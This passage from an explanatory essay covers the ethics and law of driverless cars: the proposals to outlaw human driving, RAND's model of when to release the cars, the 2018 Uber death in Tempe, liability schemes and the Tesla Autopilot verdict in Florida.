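Shared rides would reduce driving without a charge, but passengers would have to share far more than they do now. With 44 per cent of its miles empty, a taxi would need an average of about 2.7 passengers per trip to carry as many people per mile as a private car with 1.5. If empty running fell to 20 per cent, it would still need about 1.9, while Waymo averages 1.4. Picking up a second passenger often means a detour, and for part of the trip only one of them is aboard. In pooled Uber and Lyft trips before the pandemic, passengers rode without a second party for 48 per cent of the miles. Bruce Schaller, a transport analyst, calculated that this share would have to fall to 20 per cent, and four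 other improvements would be needed, just for pooled services to cause no more driving than their customers had done before.

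## The proposal to outlaw human driving

Some philosophers argue that if driverless cars become safe enough, the law should limit human drivers, whereas campaigners in San Francisco want limits on driverless taxis. In 2015, Elon Musk predicted a ban on human driving. *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (2015), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, reports his estimate that the switch to driverless cars would take about 20 years and his remark that "you can't have a person driving a two-ton death machine".

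Sparrow and Howard (2017), philosophers at Monash University in Australia, made a moral argument for banning human driving in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. They had noticed that every engineer's talk on driverless cars began with the number of people who die on the roads. If saving lives is the reason to build the cars, they argued, it is also a reason to stop people driving.

### The argument step by step

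1. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it.
2. Road travel is worth some risk to others. The public accepts the risk that travel requires but resents any more than that, which is why it supports laws against drunk driving.
3. A driverless car that is more dangerous than a human driver adds needless risk, so it is wrong to sell one.
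4. Once driverless cars are safer for third parties than human drivers are, anyone who chooses to drive adds needless risk.
5. Driving is then morally like drunk driving, and it should be illegal.

Sparrow and Howard argue that a journey no longer needs a human driver once a safer computer can make it, so the extra risk serves no purpose. The person at the wheel becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". They don't claim that people have no right at all to endanger others. Every driver does so, and governments could save lives by lowering speed limits but often choose not to.

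They say little about why the comparison with drunk driving holds. Bhargava and Berkey try to explain it in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They start from the principle that if two ways of doing something are equally available, work equally well and cost about the same, you must not use the one that puts others at significantly higher risk. Drunk driving shows that people owe each other slightly more than this, because the law requires a sober driver even when finding one is a nuisance. Riding in a driverless car would usually be less of a nuisance, so anyone who thinks drunk driving is wrong should also think it wrong to drive when a safer driverless car could make the trip.

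One objection is that a drunk driver misuses the car, whereas a sober one uses it as its makers intended. Bhargava and Berkey reply that this makes no difference to the person who gets hit.

Sparrow and Howard's conclusion applies only if driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, work as well and put others at less risk. In 2026 nobody can buy a driverless car, and driverless taxis run only in certain cities. Sparrow and Howard also had in mind cars that could handle city streets and sealed country roads generally. The proposal is therefore about the future, although Waymo's record already provides some evidence on safety.

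### Two routes through the courts

Sparrow and Howard expected lawsuits to push governments towards a ban. In one kind of case, someone takes the wheel of a car that could have driven itself and seriously injures another person, who sues the driver for negligence. If the victim's lawyers could show that the computer was much less likely to crash, either in general or in that situation, Sparrow and Howard thought the victim would probably win. After that, anyone who took the wheel of such a car would risk heavy damages, and pressure for a ban would grow.

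Victims, their relatives or the government could also sue the manufacturer, either for selling a car that can't drive itself or for letting people override one that can. American courts can judge a design by a risk-utility test, which weighs its dangers against its benefits. Once a safer alternative exists, a company would have difficulty arguing that it did not foresee injuries from human driving. The terms customers accept at purchase might protect it from their lawsuits, but those terms would not bind an injured pedestrian.

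Financial incentives could have a similar effect without a court case. Sparrow and Howard expect insurers to charge less for cars that humans cannot drive, and they expect hire companies to prefer them.

The suits against drivers depend on proof that the computer is safer. Sparrow and Howard expected the data to appear very quickly once the cars were on the road, but Waymo is still the only American operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so a lawyer could not prove that any other company's cars are safer. Driver assistance would not help the case, because a human is supposed to supervise it, and people tend to stop paying attention when they supervise.

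These suits would also give people who love driving a reason to choose an old car that can't drive itself, because only people whose cars can drive themselves would risk being sued. Sparrow and Howard suggest that governments might forbid manual driving only in cars that can drive themselves, which has the same drawback.

### Average drivers and good drivers

A small share of drivers, mostly young or reckless, cause most road deaths, so a driverless car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge this, but it matters more for a ban than they recognize.

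Suppose 100 people drive the same distance. Ninety of them have one crash each and the other ten have 11 each, which makes 200 crashes, or two per driver on average. The table uses invented figures to show how many crashes would remain if everyone switched to driverless cars, and if only the ten worst drivers did.

| Driverless car compared with the average driver | Its crashes over one driver's distance | Total if everyone switches | Total if only the ten worst switch |
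|---|---|---|---|
| 10% safer | 1.8 | 180 | 108 |
| 50% safer | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% safer | 0.4 | 40 | 94 |

If driverless cars are only 10 per cent safer than the average driver, a ban on human driving would nearly double the risk that the ninety good drivers in a group of a hundred pose to others. Unlike drunk drivers, these ninety put others at less risk than the computer would. The government would save more lives by banning only the ten worst drivers. If the cars are 80 per cent safer, a general ban would save many more lives than the narrower one.

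In his blog post *A lot of arguments for legalizing autonomous vehicles in your city*, Masley proposes something close to the targeted version. He argues that American authorities find it hard to take away dangerous drivers' licences because in most places people can't manage without a car. If driverless cars were widely available, a court could order a dangerous driver to use only those.

Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to surpass the best human drivers soon after they surpass the average one. They add that governments should consider total harm on questions of public health, because waiting for a car as good as the best driver would protect a few people and endanger many more. That is a good reason to allow cars that are slightly safer than the average driver, but it doesn't justify making everyone use them.

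Waymo's cars are probably past this difficulty on the streets where they work. Their crash rate is less than half the rough estimate for sober, attentive human drivers. The best evidence on third parties is that their rate of injury crashes with pedestrians is 93 per cent below the human benchmark. Nobody has measured the best human drivers, and people are poor judges of whether they are among them. Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon who campaigns for driverless cars, notes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that nearly every driver believes they are above average.

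### Risks that people already accept

Driving 20 miles at 70 mph instead of 60 saves just under three minutes, but the car carries 36 per cent more kinetic energy into a crash at that speed. Most people do not think driving that much faster is comparable to drunk driving. If they are right, it is hard to see why ordinary sober driving would be comparable to it.

Bhargava and Berkey accept part of this challenge. They think that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong already, as is taking a Hummer through a street full of pedestrians when a smaller car would do. They don't condemn large SUVs in general, because an SUV can carry more and protects its occupants better, and their principle doesn't require people to endanger themselves. It also doesn't require people to take the bus, which may be slower and less flexible. But they count even a 5 or 10 per cent increase in risk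 to others as significant. By that standard, saving three minutes also looks like a poor excuse, so their principle rules out more everyday driving than they discuss. One can conclude that people drive too fast or that the principle is too strict.

In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) give a different explanation of why people put up with traffic. They use a thought experiment about a hand grenade, adapted from the philosopher Jason Brennan, to argue that the risk from each driver is not negligible and that people accept such risks only if they get something in return. The obvious return is being able to travel by car themselves. If driverless cars offered the same mobility with much less danger, people would have little reason to go on accepting the risk of human driving.

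Müller and Gogoll support a ban only in regular traffic and only if driverless cars are significantly safer. They also propose a compromise for people who love driving. They note that countries balance safety and convenience differently but usually forbid risks that seem unnecessary. Even on the German Autobahn, which has no general speed limit, a driver can be liable if excessive speed was a major factor in a crash.

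### Speed limiters and alcohol locks

If the aim is to reduce needless risk, there are cheaper remedies that leave people free to drive. A speed limiter stops a car from exceeding the limit, and an alcohol lock stops it from starting until the driver passes a breath test.

Sparrow and Howard respond in a footnote to a reviewer who pointed out that concern about road deaths had not made people want speed limiters. They answer that drivers see a limiter as taking something away from the car, while a driverless system adds something, so the public will be less forgiving of people who refuse the driverless system. This may be a good prediction about attitudes, but it does not show that a ban is fairer than a limiter. The contrast also stops being true once the government bans human driving, because a ban takes away far more than a limiter does.

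History suggests that people resist both kinds of restriction. Slotkin describes how American regulators in 1974 required a device that stopped a car from starting unless the people in front were wearing seat belts. A heavy shopping bag on a seat could trigger it, drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within a year.

Speed limiters and alcohol locks probably would not prevent most crashes. Speeding and incapacity together played a part in at most a third of the crashes that Mueller and colleagues studied, and neither device would stop a driver from going too fast for the conditions or falling asleep. Waymo's taxis, by comparison, crash about two-thirds less often than human drivers. Limiters and locks might prevent a larger share of deaths, since Mueller's data miss much late-night drunk driving.

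Safer roads can also save many lives. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, an analysis by the American public health agency CDC, compares the United States with 27 other rich countries. Between 2013 and 2022, American road deaths rose from 10.41 to 12.76 per 100,000 people, while the median change in the other countries was a 19.4 per cent fall. If the United States had matched that fall, its 2022 rate would have been 8.39, about a third lower, and some 14,500 fewer people would have died that year. Helsinki, which lowered its speed limits over decades, had no road deaths in the year to July 2025, according to Slotkin.

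Bhargava and Berkey's principle would still apply if driverless cars remained much safer after a country had fixed its roads and fitted every car with a speed limiter. But the case for a ban would be weaker, because the ban would save fewer lives while restricting freedom just as much. RAND's *The Road to Zero*, a plan for ending American road deaths by 2050, relies on road changes, enforcement and lower speeds as well as automation.

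### The freedom to drive

Engineering Ethics Blog (2019) recalls that the car gave people, and especially women, the freedom to travel whenever they liked rather than on a train timetable. The post finds no obvious reason why driverless cars would limit that freedom. They would give more freedom to people who cannot drive.

Much depends on who controls the driverless cars, though. Waymo took its California cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, and Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped for four months. These suspensions were only inconveniences because people had other ways to travel. If human driving were illegal, a company's decision to suspend service could leave a town without cars. Bhargava and Berkey's condition that driverless cars be as reliable as ordinary ones covers this risk, but a private owner who depends on a company's software updates might never be quite as independent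 as the owner of an ordinary car.

Seidman and Gaon (2020), law professors who favour introducing a ban gradually, describe other losses in *A Future without Human Driving*. They think driving has a democratic side, because drivers share the road with people of every age and temperament and have to make allowances for them. The driving licence is probably the most widely held government permit, and its requirements are fairly easy to meet. They admit that these concerns may be little more than sentimental, and treat them mainly as reasons to go slowly.

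Bhargava and Berkey consider losing the pleasure of driving a modest loss. Nobody would excuse drunk driving because staying sober is less enjoyable, and people could still drive on private roads and racetracks. Someone who enjoys driving through the countryside might find a racetrack a poor substitute, but it is hard to argue that the difference justifies another person's death.

Another reply is that showing it is right to use a driverless car does not show that it is wrong to drive. For this reason, Dakota Digital Academy's *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* calls a duty to use driverless cars an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. The paper adds that it also matters whether people consent to a risk, whether there are safer alternatives and who gets the benefits. Consent can support either side, because a pedestrian has not agreed to share the street with human drivers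 any more than a passenger who distrusts computers has agreed to ride with one.

Masley would legalise driverless cars without requiring anyone to use them. He points out that cities still allow motorcycles, although they are far more dangerous. The comparison supports the right to ride in a driverless car better than the right to go on driving, because much of a motorcycle's danger falls on the rider.

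### People who cannot afford the new cars

An immediate ban would strand people who can't afford a new car, particularly where public transport is poor. When Sparrow and Howard wrote, the average car was 9.8 years old in the European Union and 11.4 in the United States, so they expected human drivers to remain for many years. They therefore suggest setting a date after which manufacturers could no longer sell cars that people can drive.

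Bhargava and Berkey judge the cost person by person. A trip that costs 25 per cent more might be a modest expense for a rich traveller but a serious one for a poor traveller, so the same drive could be wrong for the rich traveller and acceptable for the poor one. A law can't easily make that distinction. Bhargava and Berkey would ban the sale of new manual cars for public roads but still let people buy and drive used ones. They suggest tax credits for buyers, extra taxes on manual cars, or a government scheme to buy old cars while driverless cars are still more expensive.

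These measures would affect people unequally. A tax credit helps people who can afford a new car, and a ban on new manual cars would probably make used ones more expensive, because no more would be made. Sparrow and Howard's preferred future might be better for people on low incomes. They want governments to support shared driverless rides and minibuses that connect homes with railway stations, and eventually to discourage private car ownership.

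### When to release the cars

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used to explore 500 possible futures for American roads. Two of them illustrate how waiting for perfect autonomous vehicles could lead to more deaths.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) |
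| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the full study, RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, waiting to introduce the cars until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer never saved more lives in the long run. At best the totals were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

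A rough calculation shows why early release saves more lives. If human drivers would otherwise kill 40,000 people a year, and the cars' safety and share of travel both rise in a straight line, early release saves about 840,000 lives by 2070 and late release about 430,000, close to the ratio RAND found. Early release saves only 57,000 of those lives in the first 15 years. It saves the rest later, because many people already own driverless cars by the time the cars are very good.

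The result therefore depends on the assumptions that buyers take decades to switch and that the cars improve mainly by driving many miles among the public. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that the cars could improve quickly without wide use. Waymo's record casts some doubt on this, since its taxis reached an injury-crash rate 82 per cent below the human benchmark while they were still a tiny part of traffic. But they improved on public roads, and only in selected cities.

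Sparrow and Howard's bar on early sale is mostly consistent with RAND's advice, since both would release a car that is slightly safer than the average driver. They could disagree about a car that is slightly more dangerous. If such a car started out 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers and still became 90 per cent safer within 15 years, the same rough calculation gives about 30 extra deaths in the first year and a half and some 830,000 lives saved by 2070. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) raises the question of whether to accept small short-term risks for larger long-term gains. Someone who counts only total deaths would accept this trade. Sparrow and Howard would forbid the sale, and the people who died would not have agreed to take part in the cars' training.

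The trade also looks less attractive because nobody knows in advance that a car will improve. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called RAND's analysis "deeply speculative" and said there was still no agreed way to measure the cars' safety, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry, and thought the right moment would probably come when the cars were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded the robotics company Nuro after working on Google's driverless cars, and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the study.

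Extra travel could also cancel a small safety gain. The Sacramento households with chauffeurs increased their driving by 60 per cent. If owners of driverless cars did the same, cars that were 10 per cent safer per mile would have 44 per cent more crashes in total. They would have to be 37.5 per cent safer per mile to keep the number of crashes the same. RAND's model allows for changes in travel, but a rule based only on safety per mile does not.

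Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, rejects the average driver as the safety standard for driverless cars. Almost no passengers die on commercial flights in a typical year, while about 40,000 people die on American roads, and he attributes the difference to what leaders decide is "safe enough". He wants governments to treat driverless cars like aircraft. Regulators could avoid a long wait under a strict standard by applying it to cars already in use, investigating every serious failure and requiring companies to fix it.

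### The public-health case

In late 2025 Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* that expanding driverless cars quickly was a matter of public health. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that Americans would have declared war on a disease that killed more than 100 people a day. In a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Slotkin compared Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be wrong. Schneier thought the article sounded as if Waymo had paid for it. *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (Axios, 2026) reports that Slotkin says he receives no payment for his advocacy and has no financial interest in any driverless car company.

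The comparison with a drug trial is only partly apt. Doctors randomly assign patients to a treatment or a placebo, whereas Waymo chose its cities and its researchers had to construct the human benchmark. A successful trial also leads to approval of only the drug tested, not its competitors.

In May 2026 Slotkin, the cardiologist Eric Topol and 18 other clinicians, including a former US Surgeon General, published Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths*. The letter's main evidence is the study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's own researchers, along with the company's later figures. Its requests are more cautious than the comparison with a trial might suggest:

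- Congress and NHTSA should require every operator to report crashes per mile and by location, with independent audits that check the reports against police, insurance and medical records.
- States and cities should replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage driverless cars where the data support them. The letter names New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C.
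- Governments should plan now for people who will lose driving jobs.

The clinicians don't support a ban. They write that some of them love to drive and that they are "not asking anyone to surrender their keys". They also want continued spending on safer streets, speed enforcement and public transport. According to the University of Toronto's *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*, researchers in Toronto who analysed American crash data and Waymo's figures similarly saw great potential to prevent injuries but wanted regulation and oversight.

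Slotkin's essay of July 2026 comes closer to Sparrow and Howard. He predicts that driving will become a choice, and "one you'll have to explain", because the figures on safety and insurance will increasingly favour the computer. He does not call for a law against driving. He also thinks better figures won't be enough by themselves. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights and had no crashes, but the public saw videos of the ones that had stopped and blocked the road.

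## The 2018 death in Tempe and who answers for a driverless car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It is the best-known death involving an automated car. The computer was driving, but the only person a court convicted was the woman behind the wheel. Sparrow and Howard expected courts to turn against a different group, people who drove when a computer could have driven more safely.

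Uber was developing the car to drive itself, but that night it carried a supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the computer failed. The case shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility when a machine and a person both fail.

### What the car detected

The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had added its own sensors and software to the car, a Volvo XC90. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes around a mapped 11-mile loop and was going about 44 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit.

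Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The system tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
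| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | None, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software used an object's type and past positions to predict where it would go. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions, so each time it reclassified Herzberg it had no record of her movement. It also did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could have inferred from her speed and direction that she was crossing, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

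Uber could have foreseen this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its supervisors to expect people crossing away from junctions.

### Why it did not brake

The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as one that needed very abrupt braking, or braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. In an emergency the software held off braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid violent stops for false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the supervisor time to act, but the car did not alert the supervisor when the pause began.

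After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash altogether. Hard braking could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognized the emergency. If it had begun braking then, without the pause but within the limits Uber had set, it would still have hit her at roughly 31 to 35 mph. With the more abrupt braking that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed pedestrians are much more likely to survive. The greater failure was in the previous four seconds, when the car had detected Herzberg but did not predict that she would cross its path.

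The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber turned it off whenever its own computer was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reached a similar conclusion after staging the crash with a dummy on a closed course.

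### What the supervisor was doing

A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. On the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about a second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

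Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no sign of this. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive supervisor would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The road looks very dark in the car's video, but investigators who went there at the same hour could see much better than the video suggests.

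Herzberg also took a risk by crossing in front of an approaching car, away from a crosswalk, and she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. The road design may have encouraged her to cross there, much as in Zipper's example of the badly signed speed limit. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath leading to the road, although signs told people not to cross. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

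### The company and the state

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of supervisors and failure to deal with their fading attention, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax regulation.

Until the autumn of 2017 Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one supervisor, which let it run more cars. Managers could have used the cameras to check on supervisors, but they rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 supervisors who had broken the ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The division had more than 1,000 staff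 but no dedicated safety manager.

Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test cars with a person inside, so Uber had submitted nothing. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB reported 20 months later, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. Federal oversight was voluntary, and only 16 companies had sent NHTSA a report on their safety plans, although 62 had permits to test in California.

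Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and its software no longer delayed braking or discarded an object's past positions. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with the new software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and missed Herzberg.

### The legal outcome

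Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019). The criminal case went to prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that she gave no reasons.

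Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone, and said a crash had been a matter of "when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

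The conviction is easier to defend than the decision not to charge Uber. Vasquez broke a clear rule, and an attentive person could probably have saved Herzberg. But Uber's managers had removed the second supervisor, turned off the Volvo's automatic braking and rarely checked the cameras. The prosecutor gave no reasons for her decision, so it is unclear whether she thought these choices were lawful or merely too hard to prosecute.

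### Why supervisors stop paying attention

Psychologists call the tendency to stop checking a reliable machine *automation complacency*. Researchers have found it in simulated factory control rooms, air traffic control and aviation accidents, and the NTSB connected it with the grounding of a passenger ship. A machine that frequently fails keeps its supervisor alert, but as it improves, the supervisor has less to correct and becomes less likely to notice a rare failure. The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency. These descriptions are compatible, because choosing to watch a programme is easier when the car has handled nearly everything on 73 previous trips.

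Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), two philosophers in Munich, doubt in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that people could supervise a driverless car well enough for the job to make sense. They cite a German figure of one injury crash for every 1.46 million kilometres driven. At 50 km/h, that is about 29,000 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work. Someone supervising a car no safer than that would have to stay alert that long for one emergency. Minor faults happen more often, but they would not necessarily keep the person ready for a serious one.

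A supervisor who notices a problem still needs time to act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control when the car asks them to. Across 520 cases from earlier research, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the request to begin deliberately steering or braking. A car doing 45 mph covers 55 metres in that time. The averages for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

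Some drivers take much longer than average to take over, so a warning timed for the typical driver will come too late for some of them. But drivers may treat very early warnings as false alarms. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane.

Most of this research measures responses to an alert. A supervisor in a test car usually has to notice the failure without one, which is harder. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably expect Vasquez to respond instantly. She responded about a second after she looked up, which is quick. She failed in the five seconds before that, so the fairer question is whether anyone could expect her to keep watching for hours.

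Better arrangements can help supervisors stay attentive. After the crash, Uber fitted a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager when a supervisor looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. Any plan to put paid monitors in driverless taxis, such as the one in Minneapolis, would need similar measures.

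### The responsibility gap

In a car with no supervisor, nobody is in Vasquez's position. Some philosophers worry about a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. They start from the idea that people deserve blame only for what they could control or foresee. Software that learns from data can act in ways its engineers did not choose or predict, and a passenger does not control the car. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* names Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, who co-wrote the argument for outlawing human driving, among those who have raised the problem.

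The Tempe death is a poor example of such a gap. Engineers decided how the software treated pedestrians and when it could brake, managers removed the second supervisor, and Vasquez looked away. Any of them could have foreseen the danger. The difficulty was dividing the blame among many people.

The fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses comes closer to a gap in responsibility, since nobody at the company seems to have intended the software change to have that effect. If a car had killed a child on the first day, it might have been hard to call any individual negligent, though a critic could say that Waymo should have tested the change better. Once the company knew of the fault, it became responsible for how quickly it acted, so such a gap may exist but only for a short time.

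### Blaming the manufacturer

The manufacturer is the obvious party to hold responsible, because it designs the car and can correct its faults. Google accepted part of the responsibility after one of its test cars hit a bus in 2016. But after a Tesla driver using driver assistance died that year, Tesla stressed that its customers had to take "control and responsibility".

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worry that full liability could discourage companies from developing cars that would save lives. If a manufacturer's cars killed four people where human drivers would have killed ten, it would have to compensate four families but would receive nothing for the six deaths prevented. But protecting manufacturers from all liability would remove a reason to make the cars safer. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore favour partial liability, if lawmakers can design it to encourage improvement.

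The worry is weaker for a taxi company, which can put the cost of claims into its fares. If its cars crash less, its claims should be lower than those of a company that employs drivers.

Blaming the manufacturer doesn't settle which company should pay when one builds the car and another writes the software, or which person inside a company is to blame. The company may also leave the business, as Uber did when it sold its self-driving division in 2020, before Vasquez's case had ended.

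### Making users share the cost

The user could be responsible for watching the road and stepping in. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept such a duty as long as it prevents crashes. They argue that if people usually couldn't intervene in time, blaming a user for a death would be a kind of defamation by the state, because the state would be publicly accusing someone of a wrong they had no real chance to avoid. Such a duty would also stop drunk, disabled and elderly people from using the cars alone.

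They prefer to hold users responsible only for taking part in a risky practice. Everyone who uses a driverless car exposes others to much the same risk, and it is largely luck whose car eventually hits someone. All users should therefore share the cost, without being blamed, through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance travelled. The scheme would cover cars that their owners maintain, update and don't tamper with.

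The cost might be small. Suppose driverless cars caused 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, half the American rate, and each family received $10 million. The fund would need 6 cents a mile, or about 20 cents for the average 3.4-mile Waymo trip in California. Injuries and miles driven without passengers would add to this.

But if users paid for everything, manufacturers would have less reason to prevent crashes, so the fund would need the right to recover money from a company at fault. The argument for making users pay also fits owners better than taxi passengers, who know little about the software and may have chosen the taxi only because it arrived first.

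### Paying victims without finding fault

A fund can also pay victims regardless of who was to blame, and German law has long made the keeper of any car liable for harm it causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Victims then don't have to prove what went wrong inside a computer, which few of them could afford to do. Separate investigators can look for the cause, as the NTSB does. It does not assign fault, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Uber's staff would probably not have explained their braking rules as openly to a prosecutor.

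Many people want someone to answer for a death, even after money has been paid and the software updated. Some philosophers call the absence of anyone who deserves punishment a *retribution gap*. One danger is that nobody is punished and the public loses faith in the law. Another is that prosecutors charge whoever was closest to the crash, because a person in the driver's seat is easier to convict than a committee that approved a braking rule.

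One way round this is for courts to punish the company by ordering it to pay more than the victim's loss. A large enough payment may change its behaviour, but shareholders bear much of the cost, and the people who made the decision may have left.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A jury in Miami imposed this kind of punishment in August 2025, in a case about driver assistance. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. His car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

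Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies a total loss of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million to punish Tesla, nearly five times its share of the compensation. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to the electric-car news site Electrek (2026).

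Tesla's lawyers asked the judge to throw out the verdict, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). One of their objections was that the jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

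Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, has asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to justify punitive damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have filed a brief asking the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would cut the total to about $170 million.

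McGee and Vasquez both looked away from the road while a computer drove. The criminal case in Tempe dealt only with Vasquez, while the civil jury in Florida could divide responsibility by percentage. Neither case shows how a jury would treat a driverless taxi. Without a driver to take two-thirds of the blame, as McGee did, the company could face most of it unless another road user was at fault.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

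Britain has tried to settle the question in advance. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, separates responsibility for how a car drives from responsibility for the person inside it.

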